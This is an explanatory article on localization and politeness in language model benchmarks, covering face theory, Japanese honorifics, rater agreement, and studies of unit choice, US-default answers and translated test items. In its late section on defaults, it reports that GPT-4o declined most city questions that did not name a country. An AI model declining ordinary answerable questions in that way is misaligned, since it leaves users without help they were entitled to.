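# Do language model benchmarks capture politeness, register and pragmatic norms?

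## Date formats, register and politeness: what localization covers

Localization is the adaptation of a text, product or test to a locale, which is a language as people use it in a particular country or region, such as Spanish in Mexico or English in India. For most of the history of software, this meant translating menus and putting dates, prices and units in the local form. Language models have widened the work because they write to people, and so also have to address them in a way they find acceptable. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score on a benchmark in Japanese or Bangla may or may not mean that the model addresses people as local norms require.

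A consultant in Chicago might send this reminder to Kenji Tanaka, a senior client in Osaka: "Hi Kenji, don't forget our meeting on 3/4/2027 at 2:30 pm. The workshop fee is $1,200. Bring last year's figures." One way to localize it for Japan is to translate the sentences and adapt the details. The date becomes 2027/3/4, the time 14:30 and the fee an amount in yen, and the family name moves to the front. Translated back into English, the message begins "Hi Tanaka Kenji, don't forget our meeting" and ends "Bring last year's figures." Tanaka would know which day to come, but the message would still greet him as casually as a school friend would and give him an order.

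A more thorough version keeps the same facts and the corrected details but changes the wording. It addresses him as Director Tanaka, opens with the customary thanks for his firm's continued business and presents the date as a confirmation. It replaces the order to bring the figures with a humble request, saying the sender would be grateful if he could bring them. The verb endings also change, because Japanese grammar marks respect.

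### What software can look up

Date, time and currency formats and name order are surface conventions, meaning that each has a fixed local answer that somebody can list. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that gives every written character a number, also maintains such a list, the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR). It includes patterns for dates, times, numbers, currency values and measurement units, along with translated names for countries, months and weekdays. Before CLDR existed, operating systems and applications mostly kept their own tables, which were often incomplete or differed for no good reason, according to Unicode's early description of the work, *Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR) Project*. The repository has since moved closer to the wording of everyday messages. Version 48, released in October 2025, added a pattern type for relative times such as "tomorrow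 at 10:00" and guidance on validating personal names, according to Unicode's *CLDR 48 Release Note*.

Surface conventions such as date formats matter, since a reader in London will take 3/4/2027 to mean 3 April and miss a meeting set for 4 March. But a programmer can store the correct format in a table, and a tester can mark an answer right or wrong without knowing who is writing to whom. The choice of a greeting such as "Director Tanaka" depends on who the sender and reader are. Even if a database held a formal and an informal greeting for every name in Japan, the software would still have to work out which one this sender should use with this reader.

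### Register, norms and two kinds of knowledge

Register is the variety of language that fits a situation. A doctor who writes "acute dyspnoea" in the notes and tells the patient's daughter "he can't catch his breath" is reporting the same facts in a different register. Register overlaps with politeness, though a formal sentence can be hostile ("The firm regards your conduct as unacceptable") and a coarse one can be friendly. Leech and Larina, in *Politeness*, give the example of a student who passes round snacks and tells a friend "Hey, don't take all of it, you greedy bastard!" Neither takes the insult seriously, and it signals closeness.

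A pragmatic norm is a shared expectation about what to say, to whom and how, in a given situation. According to Leech and Larina, a Chinese guest should decline an offer several times before accepting, whereas a British host will not usually offer the salad more than twice. Persian has a named ritual of this kind, taarof. A guest in China who accepts at once would break this norm without making any error of grammar or vocabulary. A politeness strategy is a way of wording or managing an exchange to protect the standing of speaker and listener, such as saying "could you possibly" instead of using a bare imperative.

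In *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983), the British linguist Geoffrey Leech distinguished two kinds of pragmatic knowledge. Pragmalinguistic knowledge covers which words, endings and constructions a language offers for a request or an apology, and how much politeness each carries. Sociopragmatic knowledge is about who deserves deference in a society, what counts as a large favour and when an apology is due. In the same year, Jenny Thomas used the distinction to classify misunderstandings between cultures. Leech and Larina quote one of her cases, from language classes in Russia. In British usage, a teacher who asks "would you like to read?" is politely telling the student to read, but Russian students often answered "no, I wouldn't", with no wish to be rude. This was a pragmalinguistic failure because they had mistaken a conventional request form for a question about their preferences.

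Sociopragmatic failure differs in that the listener understands the form. An English speaker may invite a friend to dinner and tell her not to worry if she has other plans. The speaker adds this out of respect for her freedom, but to a Russian, Leech and Larina write, it can suggest that the invitation is insincere, since in Russia a host shows warmth by insisting. The two speakers disagree about what a good host owes a guest.

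Leech and Larina also distinguish two scales of politeness, a difference that matters for testing. People can rank utterances on the absolute scale without any context. "Could you possibly help me?" is more polite than "Can you help me?", which is more polite than "Help me". The relative scale measures an utterance against the norm for a group and a situation, so a speaker can be too polite. "Could I possibly interrupt?", said to one's own family, may come across as cold sarcasm.

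A language model could know polite forms and still fail to recognize when to use them. Given the instruction "make this message more polite", the model only has to find the wording. A prompt that includes a passing mention that the reader is a senior client, with no guidance on tone, tests whether the model recognizes that deference is due. Much of sociopragmatic testing depends on which cues of this kind the prompt contains.

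### Face and the weight of a request

The most influential account of why people use politeness strategies comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. *Universals in language usage* (1978) compared Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English, and found close parallels in how speakers of these unrelated languages build polite utterances. Most later work cites the version reissued as a book, *Politeness* (1987).

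Their explanation starts from face, the public self-image that every member of a community wants to keep up. Negative face is the wish for freedom of action, and Hasegawa, a linguist at Berkeley, quotes its definition as a person's want "that his actions be unimpeded by others". Positive face is the wish for approval. Many ordinary acts threaten face. A request threatens the listener's freedom, a criticism threatens the listener's wish for approval, and a speaker who apologizes loses some face. A teaching page, eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, lists using the wrong term of address, deliberately or by accident, among such acts. So "Hi Kenji" threatens face two sentences before the demand for figures.

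Someone who wants a colleague to read a draft has several options. "Read my draft tonight" is bald on record, with no softening. "You always spot what I miss, have a look at my draft?" is positive politeness, because it affirms the listener. "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly look at my draft?" is negative politeness, because it acknowledges and minimizes the imposition. "I've stared at this draft so long I can't see the mistakes any more" is off record, because the speaker only hints and hopes for an offer. The speaker can also choose to say nothing.

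In the theory the choice depends on the weight of the act:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

S is the speaker and H the hearer. D is the social distance between them, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is the rank of the imposition, meaning how large a demand the act counts as in that culture. The greater their sum, W, the further the speaker should move from bald directness towards negative politeness, hints or silence. Abbaschian (2026) points out in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that Brown and Levinson present the sum as an approximation.

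For example, an employee might want somebody to read a ten-page draft overnight. Each term has an illustrative value from 1 to 5.

| Hearer and favour | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague at the next desk, reads the draft | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Department head, reads the draft | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Department head, lends a pen | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Colleague at the next desk, lends a car | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

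The draft is the same length for both readers, but the request carries twice the weight when it goes to the department head. For the colleague, "Have a look at this tonight?" will probably do. For the department head, the theory predicts an apology for the intrusion, a conditional verb and a way to decline, such as "I realise this is short notice, and I'd quite understand if you haven't the time, but might you be able to look at this?"

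Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity*, another teaching page, notes that borrowing a book takes more politeness than borrowing a pen, and borrowing a car takes more still, whoever the listener is. The formula gives the same order for any one listener. Across listeners, however, these values give borrowing the boss's pen a higher weight than borrowing the colleague's car, though few people would word the pen request more politely. Different values would reverse that order, so the formula is better for identifying which factors matter than for ranking particular requests.

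The values of P, D and R also change from place to place. Leech and Larina use scales that correspond closely to these, and also consider how strong people's rights and obligations are and whether somebody belongs to the speaker's group. They argue that in societies with short social distance, such as Russia, Greece and Israel, a request or a piece of advice threatens face less than it does in English-speaking countries. The same formula can therefore call for different wording when someone asks for the same favour in different countries. Whoever localizes the reminder to Tanaka needs sociopragmatic knowledge of a supplier's standing towards a senior client in Osaka.

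### Ide's objection: politeness without a choice

In the late 1980s two Japanese linguists, Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto, objected that this picture does not fit their language. Brown and Levinson's speaker sees a threat to face, weighs it and picks a strategy. A speaker of Japanese often has no such freedom. Honorifics, the words and grammatical forms that mark respect or social relation, come up in practically every sentence, including sentences that threaten nobody. Matsumoto's example was "today is Saturday". Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, sets out the three versions: *kyoo wa doyoobi da* in plain style, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* in polite style and *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu* in a highly deferential one. The content never varies. The speaker has to pick an ending, and the relation to the listener determines which one is right. (Korean sentence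 endings force a similar decision.)

Ide called this side of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment, in which the speaker recognises the ranks and roles in the situation and uses the forms that go with them. She contrasted it with volition, the deliberate use of strategies such as joking or seeking agreement, which is what Brown and Levinson mostly describe. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide traces discernment to the many Japanese expressions that tie an utterance to its context, and to a sense of self that distinguishes ingroup from outgroup. Matsumoto went further and attacked negative face itself, writing that the wish to preserve an individual territory seems "alien to Japanese".

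In a 1986 paper, Ide and four colleagues argued that discernment underlies politeness in every language. In their account, discernment sets the speaker's minimum obligations, and volition covers the permissible changes on top of them. They held that Japanese relies more on discernment and American English more on volition.

Usami (1997) and Fukada and Asato (1997) used the formula to defend Brown and Levinson. They argued that when the listener is a superior, P rises and so does W, so the speaker adds honorifics. Social factors then explain the three versions of "today is Saturday" without any change in content. Pizziconi sides with them in the larger dispute but finds the reply incomplete. It explains why a more powerful listener should receive more softening, but not why a remark about the day of the week needs softening at all. She seems right, and this part of the objection has held up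 best.

Pizziconi bases her own defence on how Japanese speakers use the forms. They do respect one another's territory; for example, a speaker who is about to go may ask permission ("May I leave now?") instead of announcing it ("I am going to leave now"). Honorifics also depend on more than rank. One humble verb form requires that the action benefit the listener, or at least do no harm. A student can use it to ask a teacher "Shall I write down everyone's e-mail address for you?", but "Shall I write an essay for you?" sounds wrong in the same form, even though it correctly marks the teacher's higher status. An evaluator who only counted honorifics would pass both sentences.

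Pizziconi also discusses one of Matsumoto's main examples, *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say on first meeting and which literally asks the other person for favourable treatment. Matsumoto saw the phrase as an imposition that conveys deference, which Brown and Levinson's theory should not allow. Pizziconi reads it as positive politeness because it treats the listener as someone with the standing to grant favours.

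She does concede that Brown and Levinson made too much of calculation and too little of fixed norms. Leech and Larina also take a middle position. They argue that politeness differs between languages, but that calling it all politeness would make no sense without some common pattern. The dispute affects how evaluators should score answers. A polite verb ending is almost obligatory in a letter to a senior client, so a rater can call its absence an error. But a writer can soften the request for last year's figures in several acceptable ways. A scoring rule with a single correct answer therefore suits the verb ending but would unfairly penalise good variants of the request.

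### What a benchmark score says about politeness

Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, suggests that theorists disagree about politeness partly because they confuse the everyday notion with the theoretical construct. Benchmark designers have the same problem. A designer may be thinking of face and politeness strategies, while the raters who label the answers go by what they would call polite in their own lives.

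A benchmark item usually consists of a prompt and either a reference answer or grading instructions. The headline score is the average over the whole benchmark, while a subset score covers one defined group of items. A localization benchmark might have 950 items on dates, units and currencies and 50 on forms of address. A model that got 931 of the 950 and 10 of the 50 right would have a headline score of 94.1 percent but a subset score of 20 percent on forms of address.

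A few lines of code can check a date but not deference, and human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and a grading guide and returns a label or a mark. The judge may share the blind spots of the model it grades. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) compared how people and language models use Brown and Levinson's four politeness strategies, and recommended that people review the labels that models assign. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of language-model agents in social-deduction games, cites this advice and follows it by having people review both the strategy and the meaning of its polite wordings.

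Agreement measures how often two raters, human or machine, give the same label. The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Say two raters each judge 100 replies, and each calls 90 of them appropriate and 10 inappropriate. They agree on 84, which sounds respectable. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

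kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters share hardly any common standard. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and also handles more than two raters, missing labels and graded scales. Neither coefficient measures whether the labels are right. Two raters in Chicago, for example, might agree completely that the first message to Tanaka is friendly and efficient, and both be wrong.

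Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, means that a test measures what it is named for. Research on sarcasm detection shows how a test can lack it. Models had learned to detect sarcasm from online comments that the writers themselves had tagged "/s". *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of pragmatic reasoning, reports that a later dataset, which used labels of what authors had intended, showed that the markers the models had learned differed substantially from the way speakers actually express sarcasm. The scores reported as sarcasm detection had measured how well the models found a certain kind of surface signal.

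Politeness tests can have the same flaw. A test that rewards "please", "could you" and conditional verbs measures position on Leech and Larina's absolute scale, so it would give "Could I possibly interrupt?" a high mark even at a family dinner, where the phrase is too formal. To measure relative politeness, an item has to establish who is speaking to whom, and the grade has to depend on that. *CEI* makes a related criticism of earlier research on power in language, which tried to predict the power relation from the text. In *CEI*, the relation is part of the context and affects what an utterance means. A benchmark called "localization for Japan" that checked only dates, times, currency and name order would give the first message to Tanaka full marks, and the score would be sound evidence about formats but not about whether the model can write to a Japanese client.

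## Measurement units and local facts: tests of surface localization

Models do not reliably score perfectly even on surface conventions, although the answers are simple. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) compares English and German formats: 123,456 becomes 123.456, 5.6789 becomes 5,6789 and 5:30 PM becomes 17:30 Uhr. If the user asks for German formats, the model only has to recall them, but people rarely ask. Someone in Lyon asking how hot to set the oven has no reason to add that she uses Celsius. The model has to infer where she is from something else in the conversation and then answer in Celsius.

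### CAPRI: inferring the country and choosing the unit

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested those two steps separately. Its dataset, CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), holds 4,992 English conversations in which a user and a chatbot discuss a picture. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. In one conversation, the picture shows a thermometer marked in Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the user ends by asking for the temperature. Both 104 °F and 40 °C are correct, but a French user will want the answer in Celsius. Other pictures lead to questions about distance, speed, room size and price.

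The model has two tasks. In background inference, it names the user's country. In the unit task, it answers the user's question, and a script checks whether the answer contains the local unit. Each conversation comes in six versions, which differ in how much they give away. For a French user with the thermometer, they look like this:

| Cue level | What the model sees | Cues |
|---|---|---|
| Null | The final question alone | None |
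| Neutral | The whole conversation, with neutral wording in place of the cues | None |
| One implicit cue | The conversation up to the first cue, then the question | The name Antoine |
| Two implicit cues | The conversation up to the second cue, then the question | Antoine, and a phone number in the form 06 12 34 56 78 |
| Full implicit | The whole conversation | The same name and number |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus a statement of origin | "I am from France" |

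Miao and colleagues ran the test on four model families: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in two sizes, Google's Gemma 4 in three, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The last is a fast, cheap Google model and the only proprietary one, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they chose the right unit about 30 to 60 percent of the time. Guessing often gives the right unit, since a model that always answered in Celsius would be right about temperature for nine of the ten countries. With one cue, the models identified the country around 80 percent of the time, while their accuracy on units rose much more slowly. With two cues, they identified the country almost perfectly but were still less accurate on the unit. The gap narrowed only when the user stated the country outright, and it stayed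 wide for Llama even then.

The models failed to adapt even though the prompt for the unit task included an instruction that the answer should be "customized to the user's preference and cultural background". The prompt left out only the intermediate step of working out who the user was. Real users seldom ask for this customization, and the models might well do worse without the instruction.

Miao and colleagues then had the models reason in writing before answering, a method called chain of thought. Ordinary reasoning helped, but telling the model to infer the user's background first helped much more. With that instruction, the best model in each family did at least as well on units as on countries. Gemini and the largest Qwen and Gemma models nearly closed the gap, while the smaller ones kept a sizeable part of it. With the added instruction, the smallest Gemma explicitly based its choice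 of unit on the inferred country in 3 percent of its reasoning texts, compared with 93 percent for the largest. The true shares are probably higher, because the script that counted these links looked for words such as "so" and "therefore" and missed some links that the models left unstated. The larger models evidently had both pieces of information, that Antoine is probably French and that France uses Celsius, but often failed to combine them unless told to.

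The null version also shows what the models assume about a stranger. Most models declined to guess a country, but when they did name one it was usually the US, and the larger Qwen model chose it 94 percent of the time. But they preferred metric units, which Americans mostly do not use. Prices were the exception, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars. So a model that defaults to one country does not necessarily follow all of that country's conventions. The currency default probably comes from the training text. In a large web corpus, Miao and colleagues found 113 million hits for "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in the test combined.

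### How well people do, and what the unit score leaves out

For comparison, Miao and colleagues recruited people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past fifteen years. These annotators read the full implicit conversations, took the chatbot's role and chose the right unit in 91.2 percent of cases. About a fifth of the conversations were controls with cues for an American user, which stopped annotators from giving the same unit every time. The annotators scored 75.0 percent on these controls.

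The higher figure somewhat overstates human performance. Miao and colleagues had removed annotators who pasted in irrelevant text, ignored the cues or got most of their answers wrong. Someone from France could also answer the French conversations correctly out of habit, without noticing any cue. The American controls required annotators to notice that the user was different, so 75 percent is a better measure of how well people adapt to someone from elsewhere, although it is based on only 124 answers.

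CAPRI's unit score also ignores the number, so a model that read the thermometer as 400 °C would pass. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) tested numerical accuracy in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* by asking seven open models for facts such as national income per person, food prices and distances between cities. When the prompt didn't specify a currency, the models gave income in US dollars 80 percent of the time and in the local currency 17 percent. Accuracy usually fell when the prompt requested a unit other than the model's default. On a scale where 100 means an exact answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram in countries that use kilograms, and 29 on the same prices per pound. Written reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy in models of about 70 billion parameters, but the longer answers raised the cost by roughly 180 to 300 percent, so a user whose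 currency is rare in the training data gets either a less accurate answer or a more expensive one.

### LocQA: answers for the wrong country

All of CAPRI's main conversations are in English, whereas the language of a question in Korean or Indonesian can itself suggest which country the user means. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use this cue with LocQA, a set of 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency number, the currency, the legal drinking age and the date the constitution was signed. Annotators translated each question into 12 languages and supplied the answers for 49 locales, 2,156 in all. The questions never name a country. Mor-Lan and colleagues put them, with no other instructions, to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

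To measure how far the models lean towards the United States, they could not simply count American answers, because some are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too. Their measure subtracts such coincidences:

US bias = observed frequency of the US answer − expected frequency of the US answer

The observed frequency is the share of questions where the model's response includes the US answer. The expected frequency comes from the answer key. If four countries share a language and one of them has the same drinking age as the US, that question contributes 1/4. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate the difference for each of the 11 languages other than English and average the results. Across all models, the US answer turned up in 50 percent of responses, against an expected 26 percent:

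US bias = 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24

Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Some of the errors behind this average are much more serious than others. The worst is erasure, where the US answer replaces the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model replied that the United States Constitution was signed on September 17, 1787. Erasure made up 6.5 percent of responses. In another 8.7 percent, which Mor-Lan and colleagues call selection, several local answers were possible and the model chose one that matched the US. For example, a model answered a question in Spanish about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain, where the number is 112. The most common type, at 17.5 percent, was intrusion, where the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. In their example, a model asked in Korean for the user's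 international phone code said that it depended on location and listed Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan.

That reply seems mostly harmless. The Korean user has her code, and the mention of the US takes only a second to read. Yet it raises the bias score as much as the wrong constitution does. The expected frequency also assumes one answer per question, so a model that lists several has more chances to include the American one. The problem is acute in Spanish because LocQA counts the US among its twenty Spanish-speaking locales, so a complete list of correct answers would nearly always include the US answer and score as heavily biased.

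The same problem affects comparisons between base models, which are trained only to continue text, and their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. Tuning increased US bias in every model family, which Mor-Lan and colleagues call a "Cultural Alignment Tax", but it tended to reduce the imbalance among countries that share a language. However, tuned models also list more answers per question, and this increase correlated strongly with the increase in US bias (r = 0.95). The evidence fits better with tuned models giving several countries' answers, regularly including the US one, than with them losing local knowledge. Favoring the US as the extra country is still a bias, but a milder one than the name suggests.

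The scoring seems sound. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged which of the listed answers each response gave, and it agreed with human readers on 92 percent of a sample of 80. A second judge from another developer produced almost the same US-bias scores.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) on English queries that people had typed into chatbots. When nothing in the query pointed to a country, about 9 percent of responses fell back on American laws, institutions or norms. Web search did not lower the overall rate, which was 13 percent with search on. These figures are not comparable with LocQA's, because many real queries, such as one about foods high in protein, have answers that do not depend on the country.

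### Explicit and implicit prompts

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answers green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce the "explicit–implicit localization gap". An explicit prompt names the country, for instance by adding "I live in Turkey", while an implicit prompt leaves the model to infer it, in the pumpkin example from the language alone.

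One study compared accuracy on English questions that named the country with accuracy on the same questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without the country named. Most models scored at least 10 points higher when the prompt named the country. The gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version. It reached 68 points for one small model in Bengali, though some of that may reflect the model's poor Bengali, since the comparison changes both the language and whether the country is named. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

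An evaluator can therefore get two different results from the same facts. A prompt that names the country tests recall, while one that leaves it implicit tests what the model does by default, which is closer to what most users will see. Many cultural benchmarks name the country in every item, so a model can score well on them and still give American answers to users in that country. Such items are easy to convert. *BLEnD*, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, contains multiple-choice questions about particular countries, and *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) used a language model to delete the country from each question and leave the rest unchanged.

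Implicit prompts also vary in strength. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as a dish or city name, before their questions, the gap shrank sharply. In CAPRI, one cue was enough to identify the country but not to change the unit. The task may explain the difference, since Veselovsky's models chose between two options, one of them local, whereas CAPRI's had to produce the unit themselves. A result for "implicit" prompts therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the cue and the answer format.

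Naming the country does not remove every error. When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated LocQA with the locale stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", some models still gave the US answer. Among models with over 70 percent accuracy, US answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. Naming the country can also affect open-ended writing. In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, it made stories slightly more alike, and a language model that compared the stories judged them more stereotyped.

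### Why a script can mark units but not politeness

CAPRI's short answer key lists the accepted spellings of each unit ("km/h", "kph", "kmph") and the system each country uses, and a script searches the response for a match. Britain uses Celsius for temperature and miles per hour for speed but mixes systems for lengths and areas, so Miao and colleagues had to drop British users from those two topics. Some annotators gave room sizes in *jō*, a Japanese unit, or *pyeong*, a Korean one. The key omits both, so the script would have marked the same answers wrong if a model had given them. An evaluator can fix such gaps by adding the missing units to the key.

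No such list exists for politeness, because the right wording depends on who is asking whom for what. CAPRI also has no answer key for its 1,320 conversations about loose expressions, such as whether a clock shows "afternoon" or "evening", because usage differs between cultures and no answer is simply correct. Miao and colleagues could measure only how often a model's answer changed as the cues changed. In one set of clock pictures, Gemini's answer changed from "evening" to "night" after a single cue for nine of the ten countries. The model reacted to the cue, but in almost the same way for every country, so the change doesn't show that it had adapted to any of them. A politeness test that counted only changes in wording would have the same weakness.

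Factual questions about manners also do not test whether a model follows them in its own writing. LocQA includes a question about the most common phone greeting, and a judge can check the answer in each language. A model could get the Japanese greeting right and still begin its message to Tanaka with "Hi Kenji".

### When a language belongs to twenty countries

Implicit tests may have no right answer. If someone asks in Spanish for the emergency number, no rule determines whether the model should answer for Mexico, Spain or Honduras. LocQA's measure of bias among countries that share a language gives each country equal weight. By that standard, the models overrepresent Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the US and underrepresent Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. But a question in Spanish is far more likely to come from a Mexican than from a Honduran, so favouring Mexico may be a sensible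 guess. The models favour countries with large populations, but less than proportionally. A country with ten times as many speakers scores only about 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 means equal treatment.

Population does not fully explain how well models handle a language variety, either. *It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the vocabulary and grammar of seven varieties of Spanish. All nine recognized the Spanish of Spain best, although most native speakers live in the Americas.

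The objection has some force for Spanish, English and French, but none for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian or Japanese, which each have a single locale in LocQA. If a model answers a question asked in Japanese with a fact that is true in the US but not in Japan, it has made an error under any view of defaults, unless the user lives in the US.

That exception matters because immigrants and students abroad often write in one country's language about another country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in English and Chinese. With no added instruction, the American models answered the English prompts for the US alone 29 percent of the time, named several countries 35 percent of the time, and kept to general principles another 35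 percent of the time. Chinese prompts drew answers for China alone 43 percent of the time. When Wang and Suresh instructed the models to give only one answer, 74.5 percent of all English responses assumed the US. *LUCid* (2026), a test of personalized answers, found less caution. Without information about the user, most responses to location-sensitive questions assumed a Western setting and did not mention the ambiguity.

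Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is, or state at the start which country its answer covers. This largely answers the objection, because a model does not need a correct default if it makes its assumption visible. Benchmarks would then have to give credit for asking, which current ones often do not. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions that did not name a country, and Veselovsky and colleagues recorded these refusals as failures. CAPRI requires a single value and unit, which rules out the sensible reply "40 °C (104 °F)". Such constraints help expose a default, but a low score under them does not show that the model would mislead a user who let it answer freely.

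Whether models should adapt to a presumed culture at all is a separate dispute. A response can avoid choosing by showing both versions, but this mostly works for facts and units. A Japanese letter to Tanaka cannot give the same verb both a plain and a polite ending. A clarifying question about who he is could help, but it is unnecessary if the user has already called him a senior client.

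## Translated and localized benchmarks: what changes in the test

CAPRI and LocQA were designed to compare countries, but many tests that developers run in several languages were first written in English. The best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. A team that wants such a test in another language can translate it by machine, have people correct the translation, replace the names and references as well, or write new questions locally instead.

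One question in the ARC Challenge, a set of American school science questions, is about why Nevada gets so little rain. Machine translation could put the question into Icelandic, for example, and a human could then correct the vocabulary. A localizer might replace Nevada with a dry part of Iceland, but would then have to check that the answer was still correct. An Icelandic teacher writing a question from scratch would probably ask about something else. Each of these methods usually costs more than the one before, so teams mix them. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024), a version of MMLU in 42 languages, used corrected professional translations for 14 languages, crowdsourced translations for 11 and machine translations for 16.

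### Faulty items in Icelandic

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined what these methods had produced in Icelandic. Three of the researchers read samples from twelve benchmarks and labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. In one question, where every answer option was meant to be a country or other territory, the correct answer, Turkey, appeared as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*. The question came from Belebele, a reading test whose makers say that people translated it without machine help. Another question, from a machine-translated version of ARC, consisted only of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

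Replacing names can introduce new errors. In a second machine translation of ARC, the software replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones. A question about the process that makes milk safer named its inventor as Louis Guðmundsson instead of Louis Pasteur, so the name no longer helped pupils who knew about Pasteur.

None of the items sampled from HellaSwag, a machine-translated test of common sense, were valid, and less than 10 percent of the MMLU sample was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated both versions of ARC, but 20 percent of the sampled items were valid in one and 55 percent in the other. The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and localized, had no severely flawed items.

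The raters knew which benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. The MMLU sample had only 28 items, and agreement on it was low (alpha 0.31). Ingimundarson and colleagues also did not measure whether the faults change the ranking of models. Even so, some faults are obvious without a large sample, such as the item about Louis Guðmundsson.

### Marco-Bench-MIF: from Thanksgiving to Diwali

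Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) localized IFEval, an English benchmark from 2023 with 541 prompts whose requirements a program can verify, such as "use no commas". Their version, *Marco-Bench-MIF*, covers 30 languages, including English. Google Translate produced the first drafts, professional translators corrected them, and language models looked for remaining errors. Language models then replaced names and places, moved scenarios to familiar settings and reworded instructions in the rhetorical style of each language. Three models voted on the results, and people reviewed whatever the majority rejected.

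One English prompt reads "Write a short story about a child celebrating Thanksgiving with their family". The version for India replaces Thanksgiving with Diwali and also asks for "the rituals of lighting diyas and sharing sweets" (diyas are small oil lamps). An Indian user might type this, but it is more specific than the original.

Suppose such a prompt also requires the word "family" at least three times and forbids commas. In the localized version, the keyword becomes the local word for family. The checking program counts the keyword and searches for commas. A story with enough keywords but one comma meets one of the two requirements, so it scores 50 percent when requirements are scored separately. It scores zero when whole prompts are scored, because a prompt counts only if the reply meets every requirement. A looser version of each score ignores trivial differences, such as formatting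 marks around the text. None of these scores depends on what the story is about, so a story about Thanksgiving would pass the Diwali item if it used the keyword often enough and had no commas.

Zeng and colleagues report that machine-translated items understate accuracy by 7 to 22 percent compared with localized ones. They made both versions in five languages, and their detailed results, averaged here over 25 models, show much smaller gaps:

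| Language | Whole prompts, localized | Whole prompts, translated | Single requirements, localized | Single requirements, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.3 | 48.8 | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chinese | 55.2 | 53.6 | 76.3 | 74.9 |
| Malay | 56.3 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| Spanish | 63.3 | 64.6 | 81.4 | 73.7 |
| Yoruba | 22.1 | 19.8 | 36.3 | 34.2 |

The average difference ranges from 1.3 points in favour of the translated items to 7.8 points in favour of the localized ones. In Malay, the models did slightly better on the translated items by both measures. The largest gap is in Spanish, where the models met many more single requirements on the localized items but completed slightly fewer whole prompts. This is hard to explain if both versions have the same requirements, and the scoring may be the cause. Results for individual models vary more than the averages. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet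 completed 55.5 percent of the localized prompts and 48.4 percent of the translated ones, while GPT-4o did better on the translated ones, by 56.9 to 51.8 percent.

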